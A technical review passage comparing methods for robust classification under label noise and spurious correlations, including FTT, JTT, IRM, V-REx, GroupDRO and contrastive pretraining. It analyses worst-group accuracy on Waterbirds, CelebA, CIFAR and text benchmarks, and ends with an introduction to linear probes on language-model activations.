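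Van der Veen (2023), in *A note on the variance in principal component regression*, points out that omitting an important component makes the model fit badly, and that an analyst can't detect this from the variances. Dropping components normally makes the estimated weights more stable, but Van der Veen shows that dropping an important one can make them less stable than in ordinary regression on all the measurements.

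Even when the signal lies in the leading components, a limited sample may be too small to recover them. Green and Romanov (2024), in *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression*, study data with about as many variables as examples. The sample components can then differ greatly from the true ones. In an extreme case, the leading sample components explain none of the response even though the leading true components explain all of it.

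The formulas they build on can be used to estimate the size of the problem for Waterbirds, which has 4,795 training images and 2,048 features. Suppose one direction in the representation has a higher variance than the others, which all have equal variance. The leading sample component has no systematic relation to that direction unless the direction's variance is more than 1.65 times that of the others. When it is twice that of the others, the squared cosine of the angle between the true direction and the computed one is only 0.40, and when it is three times, 0.74. Real representations have very unequal variances, so the first few components are probably accurate, and errors are more likely in those further down FTT's list of 512. PCA doesn't need labels, so adding unlabelled pictures of the same kind would help.

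These results also complicate the choice of how many components to keep. Green and Romanov examined a case that should be ideal for PCA, in which a few leading true components contain the whole signal. Even there, the best number of sample components could be a few, all of them, or a number in between, depending on the sample size, the noise and how far the leading components stand out.

Jolliffe recalls the earlier practice of judging each component by its association with the response instead of its variance. Here the recorded training labels are the wrong response for this, but the held-out data for last-layer retraining are suitable if the spurious correlation is broken there. FTT selects components before using those data, and the new layer can't recover a direction that PCA has dropped. The trained copy of the network may still contain that direction, since it starts from the complete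 pretrained representation, but whether it keeps a core feature with little variance again depends on label quality.

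## What do the image experiments show, and do other remedies do as well?

Ye and colleagues compared FTT with ERM and three other remedies on Waterbirds and CelebA. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network by ERM, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first misclassified. CVaR-DRO, a form of distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the average loss over a fixed share of the training examples, those with the highest loss. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) divides the training data into environments, such as photographs from different places, and penalises predictors whose relation to the label changes between environments.

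All the networks were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet with ImageNet's labels. Ye and colleagues trained each one on images with some labels flipped, fitted a new final layer to held-out images that also had some flipped labels, and measured accuracy on clean labels. They set FTT's unsupervised fraction to 0.25. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset and core noise | ERM | IRM | CVaR-DRO | JTT | FTT |
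|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 0% | 95.0 | 95.3 | 94.3 | 93.3 | 94.5 |
| Waterbirds, 2% | 93.6 | 94.1 | 93.8 | 89.7 | 93.6 |
| Waterbirds, 4% | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 85.3 | 92.9 |
| Waterbirds, 6% | 90.8 | 91.5 | 77.8 | 86.8 | 92.8 |
| Waterbirds, 8% | 88.5 | 88.8 | 77.8 | 82.0 | 92.7 |
| Waterbirds, 10% | 87.6 | 87.9 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 92.4 |
| Waterbirds, mean | 91.4 | 91.7 | 85.7 | 86.0 | 93.1 |
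| CelebA, 0% | 95.0 | 95.2 | 92.9 | 94.4 | 95.3 |
| CelebA, 10% | 92.4 | 92.8 | 91.1 | 80.5 | 93.1 |
| CelebA, mean | 94.2 | 94.2 | 91.9 | 90.4 | 94.5 |

On Waterbirds, FTT has an advantage over ERM only at 6% core noise and above. At lower levels the two are within half a point of each other, so FTT's average lead of 1.7 points depends on how many high-noise settings the average includes.

The tables have no error bars. A lead of 4.8 points over ERM at 10% noise is about 139 of the 2,897 test images on each background, too many for chance in the choice of test images to explain. On CelebA, the average lead of 0.3 points is about nine of the 3,026 women in the test set, which chance could easily explain.

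On Dominoes, FTT averaged 78.1% worst-group accuracy across the 25 combinations of noise, 4.1 points more than ERM. The largest gain was 9 points. These experiments used a ResNet-18, with five runs per setting.

These results come from FTT's own designers. In the ablation of *p*, pretrained features with no further training averaged 92.9% on Waterbirds, only 0.2 points behind FTT, but on CelebA they averaged 92.2%, well behind both FTT and ERM. FTT's practical advantage is therefore that it comes close to the better of the pretrained and ERM representations, or slightly beats it, without anyone needing to know in advance which is better. The experiments don't compare FTT with two ERM-trained networks whose features are joined in the same way, which would be a fairer comparison because FTT's finished model contains two encoders and ERM's only one.

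### What the worst-group scores can hide

Ye and colleagues split the test images by background alone. Each background has 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds, so a classifier that always predicts "landbird" gets 77.8% on both. With the usual four groups, its worst-group accuracy would be zero. CVaR-DRO scores exactly 77.8% in both average and worst-group accuracy at 6%, 8% and 10% core noise, so it was almost certainly predicting "landbird" for every image. JTT was less than a percentage point better at 10% noise.

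This leniency also makes FTT's 92.4% hard to interpret. At that accuracy, FTT misclassifies about 220 images on one background. If all of them showed waterbirds, it would recognise only 66% of the waterbirds there, and the same calculation gives 44% for ERM. The true figures are probably higher, because some of the misclassified images will show landbirds.

CelebA has a similar problem. A rule that calls every woman blond and every man non-blond would be right for 82.0% of the women and 97.7% of the men in the test set, so its worst-group accuracy would be 82.0%, higher than JTT's at 10% noise. Blond men, the hardest of the usual four groups, make up 180 of the 7,715 men and hardly affect the score.

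Dominoes does not have this weakness, because cars and trucks are equally common with each digit in the test set and always giving the same answer scores 50%. The gain on Dominoes is therefore better evidence that FTT keeps more of the core feature.

### Datasets with no added noise

Ye and colleagues also tried FTT on PACS, Office-Home and VLCS, three collections that each have images from four domains, such as photographs and sketches. They added no label noise, trained on three domains, refitted the final layer on the fourth and measured accuracy there. The methods compared included GroupDRO, which minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

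| Dataset | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO | FTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 91.7 | 72.4 | 93.0 | 94.1 |
| Office-Home | 76.6 | 48.3 | 78.6 | 79.4 |
| VLCS | 83.3 | 64.4 | 83.5 | 85.6 |

FTT did best on ten of the twelve test domains. Since the labels were clean, this suggests that a frozen second set of features can help for reasons unrelated to label noise.

The figures for IRM are suspiciously low. Qiao and Low also ran it on these datasets, with 10% of the training labels flipped and no last-layer retraining, and got 80.4%, 61.2% and 74.6%. They searched over 20 sets of hyperparameters (settings fixed before training), whereas Ye and colleagues used the defaults. This difference probably explains much of the gap.

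### Hard examples and wrong labels

Like the retraining methods SELF and RAD, JTT assumes that most misclassified examples are exceptions. Wrong labels undermine that assumption. Suppose the first network classifies the Waterbirds training images entirely by background, and 10% of the labels flip at random. It misclassifies the 216 exceptions that still have correct labels, but also about 456 ordinary images with wrong ones. Two thirds of the examples that receive extra weight are then mislabelled.

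The flips in Ye and colleagues' experiment are worse for JTT. This network misclassifies 240 images at every noise level, but at 4% core noise 96 of them are mislabelled ordinary images, and at 10% nearly all are. The recorded label on each of those images contradicts both the bird and the background, so giving them extra weight teaches the second network nothing useful about either. This is consistent with JTT's fall from 93.3% to 78.6%.

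CVaR-DRO has the same weakness. In this experiment it focused on the fifth of the training set with the highest loss, or 959 images. At 10% core noise, about 480 images are mislabelled, enough to fill half of that fifth.

This alone does not explain why its accuracy dropped from 92.8% to 77.8% between 4% and 6% noise. Ye and colleagues took the settings for CVaR-DRO and JTT from the paper that introduced JTT. On Waterbirds, these settings penalize large weights a thousand times more strongly than the ones they used for ERM. If contradictory labels leave the network with little to learn from the examples it does worst on, such a penalty could shrink its weights until all pictures have nearly the same representation. The comparison shows that these methods can fail badly under label noise, but it is a poor guide to how well they would do with settings chosen for noisy data.

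GroupDRO doesn't have to guess which examples are exceptions, because someone has recorded the groups. But groups usually depend on the label as well as the background. If 10% of the labels in Waterbirds were flipped at random, the group recorded as waterbirds on land would contain about 50 real waterbirds and 350 landbirds. Seven-eighths of the group would be mislabelled, and GroupDRO would still treat it as one of the four groups to protect.

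Label spreading can distinguish exceptions from mislabelled images only when most of an example's neighbours have correct labels. In the most severe setting on Waterbirds, nearly every exception is mislabelled. FTT does not need to distinguish them when it selects its frozen features, but its trained features and final layer still learn from the wrong labels.

### How IRM responds to copied errors

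IRM uses differences between environments instead of individual mistakes. Its usual form adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. For each environment, the penalty is the square of how fast the loss would change if all the predictor's outputs were scaled slightly up or down. If such rescaling would lower the loss, the predictor is not the best one for that environment.

The linear model shows what this does when the spurious feature copies errors in the labels. The following calculation is new. Suppose two environments have the same core noise *a* but different spurious noise, *s*₁ and *s*₂. With half the squared error as the loss, the rate of change for the predictor *kc* + *wz* in environment *i* is

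(*k* + *w*)(*k* + *w* − 1)*v* + *w*(*w* − 1)*a* + *w*²*s*ᵢ

The penalty disappears only if this is zero in both environments. Subtracting one expression from the other leaves *w*²(*s*₁ − *s*₂), so if the two environments have different spurious noise, the weight *w* on the spurious feature must be zero. The core weight *k* must then be either 1 or 0, and the ordinary loss is lower at 1. The result is the pure core signal, however noisy the labels are. If the spurious noise is equal in both environments, ERM's mixture also has no penalty, so the penalty does not rule it out.

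The penalty must also be large enough. With *a* = 0.2 and spurious noises of 0.04 and 0.06, the ERM mixture, 0.2*c* + 0.8*z*, has an average loss of 0.02, compared with 0.1 for the core signal alone, and its squared rates of change add up to only 0.00008. The core signal has a lower penalized loss than the mixture only if λ, the multiplier on the penalty, is above roughly 2,000. With spurious noises of 0.01 and 0.09, a λ of about 120 is enough. Noisier labels raise the required λ, to about 3,300 in the first case when *a* = 0.5, because dropping the spurious feature then raises the training loss by more.

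V-REx, a related method, penalises the variance of the loss across environments. It also favours the core signal here, whose loss is *a*/2 in both environments. But if annotators at one hospital made more mistakes than those at another, the core signal's loss would differ and V-REx would penalise it. IRM's penalty on the core signal would still be zero in the linear model.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRM on text with this kind of copied error in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. In one set-up, they flipped some labels and then inserted words that depended on the recorded label, such as "moon" for one class and "sun" for the other. In their main experiments, the words agreed with the recorded label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In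 the test texts, the words always pointed to the wrong class.

| Task | ERM, no flips | ERM, 25% flipped | IRM, no flips | IRM, 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a book review helpful? | 41.2% | 6.1% | 67.6% | 67.2% |
| Is a film a thriller or a romance? | 51.6% | 7.5% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| Which of four topics is a news article about? | 80.7% | 30.9% | 73.3% | 80.5% |

These figures are for λ = 100 and are averaged over two strengths of the spurious correlation. ERM gets worse as the noise rises, much as Lemma 1 predicts, while IRM hardly changes or improves. The frozen language model was not trained on the task's labels, but ERM still failed because it fitted the final layer to data containing the spurious correlation. FTT would fail in much the same way without its retraining step.

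Grunenwald and colleagues also tested classifiers that tell two professions apart from biographies, with gender as the spurious feature. Gender matched the profession's majority gender in 99% of biographies in one training environment and 80% in the other, and this link was reversed in the test data. With 25% of the training labels flipped at random, accuracy averaged over ten pairs of professions was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM reached 47.1%, which is worse than guessing but far better than ERM's 8.4%.

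There are two reasons for caution. They chose λ partly by its accuracy on texts with the reversed correlation, and anyone who has such texts with labels could use them to retrain the last layer instead. Their results also conflict when a hidden common cause affects both the label and the inserted words. In the main results for this case, IRM leads by 7 to 46 points, but in their search over λ, ERM does better on all three datasets at every noise level.

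### IRM and V-REx against memorisation

Qiao and Low give a different reason why IRM might resist label noise, which concerns memorising individual wrong labels. For a single training example, they show that IRM's correction to the network is ERM's correction multiplied by a number that depends on the current output. When the example is labelled 1 and the output is the score φ, this number is

1 + 2λφ[σ(φ) + φσ(φ)(1 − σ(φ)) − 1]

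where σ(φ) is the predicted probability of label 1. If the number is negative, the correction reverses and makes the prediction less confident. With λ = 100, working through the formula gives a negative value for predicted probabilities between about 50.3% and 78%. An example that starts near 50% therefore has trouble becoming confident in its label, whether the label is right or wrong. The formula treats one example at a time, while IRM's penalty uses the average over an environment, so it is only a rough guide to what happens in a large dataset.

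Qiao and Low then tested the idea on Colored MNIST. Colour agreed with the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test set. ERM did about as well as the other methods when there was little label noise. As noise increased, IRM and V-REx did clearly better than ERM, with GroupDRO slightly behind them. But GroupDRO resisted the noise only temporarily. When Qiao and Low trained for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000 with 25% of the labels flipped, GroupDRO and ERM both memorised the wrong labels, while IRM and V-REx mostly did not.

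The advantage did not carry over to photographs. Qiao and Low used a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA and flipped 10% of the training labels at random. They divided each dataset into environments in two ways. One uses the four true groups as environments. The other splits the majority images equally between two environments and puts twice as many minority images in the second as in the first. The table gives worst-group accuracy without and with the flipped labels.

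| Method | Waterbirds, four environments | Waterbirds, two | CelebA, four | CelebA, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.7 → 61.4 | 81.5 → 64.6 | 88.1 → 63.1 | 71.7 → 65.4 |
| Mixup | 88.0 → 56.9 | 79.8 → 61.8 | 86.9 → 61.7 | 71.1 → 64.6 |
| GroupDRO | 84.9 → 61.9 | 82.6 → 65.6 | 87.6 → 63.0 | 71.9 → 61.7 |
| IRM | 87.0 → 58.8 | 78.5 → 63.3 | 88.0 → 59.3 | 75.4 → 62.4 |
| V-REx | 87.4 → 59.2 | 78.3 → 66.6 | 89.3 → 60.2 | 73.9 → 69.9 |

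Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. With noisy labels, IRM does worse than ERM in all four versions. V-REx beats ERM in both two-environment versions, by 2.0 and 4.5 points, but does worse in the other two. Qiao and Low conclude that resistance to label noise does not necessarily improve accuracy on real data.

One of their explanations is that the environments may be too similar. In the two-environment version of Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in about 97% of images in one environment and 93% in the other, a gap of roughly three points, compared with ten in Colored MNIST. In the linear model, the penalty on ERM's mixture depends on the square of this gap, so a small gap adds very little penalty. This may also explain why IRM stayed within 0.7 points of ERM in every Waterbirds and CelebA result from Ye and colleagues.

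Label noise can also cancel the benefit of balancing groups for ERM. In the four-environment version, ERM gives each group equal total weight, so one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. This helps when the labels are correct. With 10% flipped, ERM does slightly worse than in the two-environment version on both datasets. A plausible reason is that five or six of the 56 waterbirds on land now have wrong labels, and each has 62 times the weight of a mislabeled landbird on land.

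### Why these scores are so much lower than FTT's

At 10% noise on Waterbirds, the methods in Qiao and Low's four-environment experiment score 57% to 62%, compared with 92.4% for FTT in Ye and colleagues' experiment. Very little of that gap can be due to FTT, because ERM also scores much higher in Ye and colleagues' experiment (87.6%) than in Qiao and Low's (61.4%). That 26-point difference is due to the experimental procedure, and it is more than five times FTT's lead over ERM.

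Qiao and Low tested each network with the final layer it had learned in training, whereas Ye and colleagues fitted a new final layer to data in which the background no longer predicted the bird. Stromberg and colleagues found that balanced retraining can work well even when some labels are wrong, though their networks had first been trained on correct labels.

The test groups differ as well. Qiao and Low report results for the worst of four groups, so correct answers on landbirds can't offset mistakes on waterbirds over land. This makes their test harder, but the type of noise probably makes it easier, since their random flips are less misleading than the concentrated ones in Ye and colleagues' experiment. A direct comparison would need to test FTT, IRM and V-REx with the same flips, retraining data and test groups.

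### When finding the core feature is hard

IRM and V-REx need no data from the setting where the classifier will be used, but they need environments that reveal the spurious feature. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study how much the environments must differ. In their linear model, the spurious features depend on the label with a strength that can vary between environments. If the strength is the same everywhere, no amount of data is enough to identify the core features by their stability. Otherwise, provided every spurious direction varies enough, the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference in strength, so halving the difference quadruples the data required. Their general guarantee also requires at least one more environment than there are spurious directions, though fewer can be enough when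 the variation has a simpler structure.

They illustrate this on Waterbirds without label flips. When the environments share a strong spurious correlation, worst-group accuracy is 68% for ERM, 74% for IRM and 79% for GroupDRO. Removing the shared correlation raises these figures to 84%, 86% and 87%. ERM gains the most even though it doesn't use the environments, so much of the improvement must come from the weaker correlation itself.

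The main theorem of Zhou and colleagues concerns computing time. They construct data in which the label depends on one combination of a few measurements hidden among many, then add a spurious measurement that correlates more strongly with the label in one environment than in another. An exhaustive search can recover the right combination from a moderate number of examples, but its running time grows exponentially. They prove that, even with only two environments, any fast algorithm that came close to recovering it with the same amount of data would also solve a search problem they assume to be hard.

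The theorem covers worst cases and depends on that assumption, which is motivated by known hard problems but not derived from them. The spurious measurement is easy to spot in the theorem's construction because its covariance with the label changes between environments. The hard part is finding the few measurements that matter, which would be hard even without a spurious feature.

In a simulation with four core features among 20, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. Exhaustive search had only 4,845 possible sets to check in that case, but choosing four of a ResNet-50's 2,048 features would mean checking about 730 billion. Zhou and colleagues also list conditions under which fast methods work well, such as when an easily computed statistic clearly separates core from spurious directions. FTT's guarantee likewise depends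 on the core signal having high variance.

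## Do contrastive and other self-supervised features give the same protection?

FTT's PCA features come from an encoder trained on ImageNet's labels. Self-supervised learning instead trains the encoder without labels, on a task whose answers come from the pictures. In contrastive learning, the encoder is trained to match two altered copies of one picture among copies of many others. Classifiers trained on the resulting features are robust to random label errors, but the features can still leave out the core feature.

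### How contrastive learning works

*Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise* (Ghosh and Lan, 2021) uses SimCLR, a common version of contrastive learning, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 categories.

1. Take 1,024 images and make two altered copies of each, for instance by random cropping, blurring and colour distortion.
2. Pass all 2,048 copies through the encoder, then through a small extra network that shortens each representation.
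3. Measure the cosine similarity of every pair of shortened representations (1 means that they point in the same direction).
4. For each copy, compute exp(similarity/τ) for its partner and divide it by the sum of the same quantity over all 2,047 other copies. The loss is minus the logarithm of this fraction.
5. Adjust both networks to lower the average loss, and repeat for 1,000 passes through the data.
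6. Discard the extra network and put a classification layer on the encoder.

The fraction in step 4 is large when a copy resembles its partner and none of the other copies. The constant τ, called the temperature, sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the wrong copies that most resemble the original copy. Losses of this form are called InfoNCE losses.

### Why random errors average out

In *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) analyse a linear layer fitted to frozen contrastive features. They treat altered copies of pictures as points in a network, where two copies are more strongly connected the more likely they are to come from the same picture. They assume that the data fall into sub-classes, such as apples and oranges within the class of fruit, and that connections are about equally strong within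 a sub-class and almost absent between sub-classes.

Under these assumptions, they prove that the representation has one strong direction for each sub-class, that these directions line up well with the true labels, and that all other directions are very weak. Memorising an individual wrong label would require large weights on the weak directions, which a penalty on large weights discourages.

In the ideal case, every picture in a sub-class has the same representation, so the linear layer must give them all the same answer. The best fit is the average of their recorded labels, which amounts to a vote. Suppose a share α of the labels is wrong, spread evenly over the other *K* − 1 classes. The correct label gets 1 − α of the vote and each wrong one gets α/(*K* − 1), so the correct label wins whenever

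α < (*K* − 1)/*K*

The limit on wrong labels is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. Xue and colleagues derive the same limit for sub-classes of equal size. If all the wrong labels in a sub-class are the same, the limit is 50% regardless of the number of classes.

The analysis also covers numerical errors of variance σ² added to the labels. With a light penalty and tight clusters, the average remaining squared error is about σ² times the number of sub-classes divided by the number of examples. For ten sub-classes and 50,000 images, that is 0.02% of σ².

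The guarantee weakens when sub-classes differ in size. If the four groups in Waterbirds were the sub-classes, the largest would be 62 times the size of the smallest, and the formula would guarantee correct answers only below 1.6% noise. This bound is cautious because a separate vote in each group would usually still give the correct label with far more random label flips. The theorems also cover only how well the classifier predicts the true labels of the training images, although Xue and colleagues found that accuracy on new images closely tracked this when noise was heavy.

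### Experiments with up to 95% noise

Ghosh and Lan trained networks on noisy labels from three starting points: random weights, weights learned from ImageNet's labels, and weights learned by SimCLR on the same CIFAR images. The table gives test accuracy with the ordinary classification loss.

| Starting point | CIFAR-10, 20% noise | 80% | 90% | CIFAR-100, 20% noise | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
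| Random weights | 86.8 | 62.9 | 42.7 | 62.0 | 19.9 | 10.1 |
| ImageNet labels | 92.4 | 83.3 | 62.7 | 70.3 | 54.3 | 38.9 |
| SimCLR | 93.3 | 88.8 | 82.9 | 72.0 | 59.8 | 52.1 |

The top row comes from earlier work with a smaller network, so comparing the other two rows is fairer. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR's lead over ImageNet pretraining grows from about one point to 20. At 95% noise, SimCLR still reaches 66.1%, against 39.1% for ImageNet pretraining.

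These noise rates are less extreme than they sound, because Ghosh and Lan replace a label with a random one that may happen to be correct. At 90% noise on CIFAR-10, 19% of the images in each class still have the correct label and each of the nine wrong labels gets 9%, so the correct label is still the most common.

The advantage is much less clear when label errors follow a pattern. A vote cannot remove systematic mistakes as easily as random ones. Another test changed 40% of the labels in the affected categories to a similar category, such as cat to dog. SimCLR then scored lower than ImageNet pretraining on CIFAR-10 (88.4% against 90.2%) but higher on CIFAR-100 (54.3% against 52.4%).

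Ghosh and Lan did not freeze the encoder, so every layer could adapt to the wrong labels. Xue and colleagues explain why contrastive pretraining still helps. Early in training, a network behaves almost like a linear model, and the pretraining weakens the directions that this model would need to memorise errors, which delays memorisation but does not prevent it.

Methods designed for noisy labels can use the delay. ELR, for instance, pulls a network towards its own earlier predictions, which helps only if those predictions were mostly right. With 80% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped, contrastive pretraining raised ELR's accuracy from 69.5% to 77.7% and Mixup's from 40.7% to 74.8%. At 20% noise, each gained about one percentage point.

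### When label-free features overtake supervised ones

A more recent comparison shows how much the answer depends on the supervised method. Jeong and Hero (2025), in *Generalizing Supervised Contrastive learning*, tested SimCLR against ordinary supervised training and supervised contrastive learning (SupCon). SupCon pulls together images with the same recorded label, so a wrong label pulls an image towards the wrong class. SupCon compares each image with the average of its class, while MedSupCon, one of their new variants, uses the median, which outliers affect less. The table gives accuracy on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten categories.

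| Label noise | Ordinary training | SupCon | MedSupCon | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.1 | 77.7 | 79.0 | 64.5 |
| 10% | 62.7 | 71.9 | 75.2 | 64.2 |
| 30% | 49.7 | 62.9 | 66.4 | 61.5 |
| 40% | 41.0 | 51.6 | 60.8 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 34.2 | 50.4 | 57.1 | 55.4 |
| 60% | 31.2 | 28.9 | 51.6 | 52.8 |
| 70% | 29.3 | 21.3 | 32.7 | 49.4 |

By linear interpolation, SimCLR overtakes ordinary training at about 8% noise, and it overtakes SupCon at about 32% and MedSupCon at about 56%. Even for one dataset, then, the noise level at which label-free features become preferable depends on the method they are compared with.

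SimCLR's encoder never uses the labels, yet its accuracy falls by 15 points, probably because the final classifier was learning from noisy labels. Jeong and Hero do not state which labels they used for it here. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, they fitted the final classifier to correct labels, which better isolates the quality of the features. With 30% label noise during encoder training, accuracy was 80.7% for ordinary training, 86.4% for SupCon and 84.4% for SimCLR, which the noise could not affect in this experiment. Wrong labels had thus made the ordinary supervised features worse than label-free ones, but SupCon's were still better.

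The ranking reverses when the pictures are noisy and the labels are correct. Jeong and Hero added heavy random noise to CIFAR-10 images, with a standard deviation of 70 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 68.3% with ordinary training, from 93.5% to 56.5% with SupCon and from 84.4% to 41.0% with SimCLR. They attribute SimCLR's drop to its complete dependence on similarities between images. A network can learn from labels that the noise is irrelevant. Without labels, the noise may even help with the matching task, because two copies of one noisy picture can share some of the noise pattern.

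### How an easy feature can crowd out the core one

The same thing can happen with a background. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) explains why an encoder that minimises the InfoNCE loss may still discard useful features. This effect, called feature suppression, can occur when the remaining features are enough to match the copies.

In the matching task, finding an image's partner among 2,047 candidates takes about 11 bits of information. Knowing whether the bird is a waterbird supplies at most 0.8 bits, because 23% of the training images show one. The shapes of trees, the shoreline and the light could supply all 11 bits, so a low contrastive loss is no evidence that the representation contains information about the bird.

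Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) show theoretically in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* that label-free contrastive training can learn easy features that are irrelevant to the class and suppress harder ones that matter. They attribute this to gradient descent's bias toward simple solutions. Supervised contrastive training can instead merge the sub-classes of a class and lose the features that distinguish them.

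They propose adding dimensions to the representation and improving the image alterations. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* proposes a third remedy, implicit feature modification, which trains the encoder to tell images apart by several features at once. This reduced suppression and improved results on later tasks, with no computational overhead.

The choice of alterations matters because a feature helps with matching only if both copies of an image still have it. Strong colour distortion makes colour unreliable for matching. In Colored MNIST, that would weaken the spurious feature, but in CelebA it could weaken the core feature, hair colour.

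Cropping is risky for Waterbirds. If one crop shows a gull and the other shows only the lake behind it, they share only the water. The lake crop could also have come from a picture of a landbird, so it connects waterbirds to landbirds. This breaks the assumption that sub-classes are nearly unconnected, and the images may cluster by scenery.

Pasting the bird onto a different background in each copy would have the opposite effect, because the copies would then share only the bird. This method would need no class labels, but whoever designs the alteration must already know that the background is spurious.

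### Supervised and self-supervised encoders on Waterbirds

*Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) compared three frozen encoders on Waterbirds with no added label noise. The ResNet-50 and the larger RegNetY were trained on ImageNet labels, while DINOv2 was a self-supervised vision transformer.

For each number in a representation, they measured how strongly it depends on pixels inside the bird's outline compared with those outside. They kept only the numbers that depend most on the bird and fitted a linear classifier to the biased training images. For the ResNet-50, keeping 100 of the 2,048 numbers raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. RegNetY also improved, but DINOv2 got worse, most likely because its individual numbers depend on both bird and background.

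A core feature can be recovered even when no single number in the representation encodes it. Darbinyan and colleagues therefore trained a linear transformation to split each representation into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background, and a remainder. Classifiers that used only the bird part had much better worst-group accuracy with all three encoders. For the ResNet-50, it rose to 78.7%.

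DINOv2's features therefore contained information about the bird that a linear layer could extract. However, learning the split required bird and background labels for every training image. The encoders also differ in architecture and size, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of self-supervision.

In the same study, using PCA to reduce the original ResNet-50 representation to 20 components lowered worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 51.3%. Darbinyan and colleagues note that the principal components usually contain spurious features. PCA helped only after the split, when 20 components of the bird part gave 81.7%. For comparison, classifiers trained on images with evenly divided backgrounds averaged 82.9%.

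This shows that a small set of principal components gives no protection to a classifier trained on the biased images. It is consistent with the good results for FTT, which keeps hundreds of components and retrains the last layer on balanced data.

### Using neighbours to repair labels

If images of one class lie close together, we can also use their positions to find wrong labels. The label spreading described earlier relies on this. With 20% random label noise, a majority vote among five neighbours of the right class is correct 94% of the time. This falls to 84% at 30% noise, so more neighbours are needed.

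Stromberg and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from an existing error bound. When the classes are otherwise perfectly separable, the number of neighbours should grow with the square of *p*/(1 − 2*p*), where *p* is the noise rate. Under this rule, 30% noise requires 36 times as many neighbours as 10% noise. In practice, they found that noisier labels did require more neighbours, and that one round of voting was usually enough.

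Label spreading helped most where retraining was most sensitive to label noise. On CelebA with 20% of the retraining labels flipped, RAD's worst-group accuracy fell to zero, but RAD after label spreading reached 82.3%. On CivilComments at 30% noise, spreading raised worst-group accuracy from 54.4% to 78.6%. On a coloured-digit dataset at the same noise level, the gain was under two points. RAD already performed well there without spreading, and each class formed several smaller clusters, some possibly closer to the other class than to their own.

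These tight clusters came from supervised training on correct labels. Stromberg and colleagues warn against spreading background annotations in the same way, because nothing trained the network to group images by background within a class. Label-free features could instead group images by background across classes. If they place a waterbird in a forest among landbirds in forests, the vote will change its correct label to a wrong one, removing one of the few exceptions that retraining needs.

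*Truncate-Split-Contrast* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2022) uses the geometry differently, to find mislabelled videos. For each category, it averages the features of the clips that currently seem correctly labelled and measures how similar every clip is to that average. If the similarities form two peaks, the one at lower similarity should contain the mislabelled clips.

They found that the peaks separate better with fewer features. In one test on Mini-Kinetics, a set of videos in 200 action categories, 60% of the labels were wrong. Keeping only the 200 features (out of 2,048) that vary most over time within clips raised final accuracy from 58.3% to 61.1%.

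PCA worked poorly in place of this selection. When Wang and colleagues applied it within each category, the similarities formed a single peak, and the method sorted clips into clean and mislabelled almost at random. This is probably because clips in one category differ in things like scenery and camera angle, and the largest differences need not separate right labels from wrong ones. The features were also being trained on the noisy labels. The experiment shows that PCA can fail to detect wrong labels, but it does not test whether PCA preserves core features from a clean pretrained encoder, as FTT requires.

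### Do the two kinds of robustness come together?

In the ideal case for the voting argument, the Waterbirds training images form perfectly tight clusters and a linear layer gives each cluster its most common recorded label. The table shows the worst-group accuracy that would result, calculated for this report from the sizes of the usual four groups. The third column uses the severe setting of Ye and colleagues, in which almost every exception has the wrong label.

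| What the clusters follow | Correct labels | 20% random flips | 10% core noise, half of it on exceptions | After retraining on balanced, correct data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bird | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bird and background together | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| The background | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Random label flips don't change the classifier's answers in any row. A classifier trained on a representation that encodes only the background is as resistant to the flips as one trained on a representation that encodes the bird, but it gives the same wrong answers with or without noise. Retraining the final layer cannot correct them, because the background-only representation doesn't distinguish the two kinds of bird.

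In the middle row, label-free features protect the information about the bird, but the classifier still fails when nearly all the labels in a small cluster are wrong. Better labels then fix the classifier completely without any change to the encoder.

Tighter clusters therefore make a classifier more resistant to random label noise, but its resistance to spurious features depends on what the examples in each cluster have in common. Real representations fit this description only roughly, but an encoder's high accuracy under label noise on CIFAR is still weak evidence of how it would handle birds on the wrong background.

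Testing how label noise and spurious correlation interact requires varying both. Stromberg and colleagues varied the noise but kept each dataset's correlation fixed. Ye and colleagues varied both on Dominoes, but their features were pretrained on ImageNet's labels. Grunenwald and colleagues came closer to testing self-supervised features, since their frozen language model had not learned from the task's labels. They varied both the share of flipped labels and the strength of the spurious correlation, and found that an ordinary final layer still relied on the inserted spurious words.

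## Do label-free features help classifiers built on language-model activations?

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). These activations represent the text much as an image network's output represents an image. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on the activations to detect a property of the text, such as whether a user intends harm. The language model stays frozen during this training, so wrong labels can affect the probe but not the features it uses. Adding another label-free step between the activations and the probe might still give some protection.

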